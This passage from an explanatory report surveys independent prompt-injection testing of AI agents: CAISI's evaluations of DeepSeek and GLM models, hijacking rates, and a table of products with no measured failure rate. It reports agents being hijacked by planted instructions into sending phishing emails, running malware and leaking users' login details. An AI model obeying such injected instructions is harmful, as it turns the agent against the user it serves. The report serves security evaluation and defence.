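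The closest equivalent for OpenAI is CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent, which combined a hijacked model with two ordinary software flaws. For Muse, it is the chain of flaws that could let a malicious web page expose private chats. It is unclear whether researchers have found anything similar in Alibaba's Qwen app.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It planted malicious instructions in simulated tasks and measured how often agents followed them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, followed the instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away the user's login details.

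A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the actual rates for one test, in which DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the best American model sent none.

The comparison calls for caution because the results don't include any protection that DeepSeek adds to its hosted service. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own computers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out. The results are still relevant to a company that runs the weights itself.

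The other is political. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI did the work under a government plan that required it to evaluate Chinese models. The measurements may still be right, but this is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

Other studies support this finding. In the public competition, participants found a successful attack on DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they tried. The adaptive attacker built by Chen and colleagues succeeded against the same model on 95% of tasks, and on 90% of those that required a change in an application.

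CAISI's follow-up evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May (CAISI, 2026), covers only the model's abilities and cost, not hijacking. Some critics called it a "hit piece" because it used private tests that developers of open-weight models couldn't prepare for, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). CAISI replied that it had committed to its set of tests in advance. The dispute was about V4's abilities, so it has little bearing on the hijacking results.

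CAISI did test V4 for hijacking two months later, as a comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese company's model. CAISI gave each model simulated emails, calendar entries and documents and tried 31 publicly known attacks, then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models tested, including V4, but easier to hijack than the American ones.

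The American models had their developers' extra safeguards switched on, while V4 had none. A company that downloads V4 would also run it without safeguards unless it added its own. The test is also private, which keeps developers from training on it but prevents outsiders from repeating it.

The agents in that test used text-based tools, and DeepSeek V3.1 can't process images. None of these results measures how well a DeepSeek model resists attacks while operating a screen.

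There seems to be no equivalent government evaluation of Alibaba's models. NIST's list of the centre's work in December 2026 includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but no Qwen model. The best independent evidence is the competition's result for Qwen3 VL, which is older than Qwen-CUA.

### Products without an independent failure rate

By early December 2026, independent researchers appeared to have published no failure rate for most of the products that people can now use. The table lists the closest evidence for each one:

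| Product | Closest independent evidence | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | CAISI's attack, which worked about half the time | How often simpler injections succeed |
| ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's desktop control | Tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in other harnesses | The effect of the products' own safeguards |
| Dots | None known | Any failure rate, including for attacks that carry over between sessions |
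| Claude in Chrome | Tests of Claude models in other harnesses | How well its classifiers and approvals work |
| Cowork | PromptArmor's demonstration of file theft | How often attacks succeed, especially with desktop control |
| Muse | Demonstrations by security researchers and Reuters | How often it is hijacked, makes mistakes or oversteps |
| Qwen-CUA (open weights) | None known; Alibaba ran RedTeamCUA itself | Whether outsiders get the same result |
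| DeepSeek Harness | CAISI's tests of DeepSeek models | Harness itself, with or without screen-control plugins |

Independent tests have covered Meta's models the least. Meta's only entry in the public competition was SecAlign-70B, a research model that can't read screenshots. None of the academic benchmarks described here includes a model from the Muse family.

Some of these gaps may soon close. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week prompt injection contest that Gray Swan was running in November 2026 against "production agent harnesses", the software that customers use. Reflection and other AI companies are paying for it. It is unclear which products the contest includes and whether Gray Swan will publish a separate rate for each.
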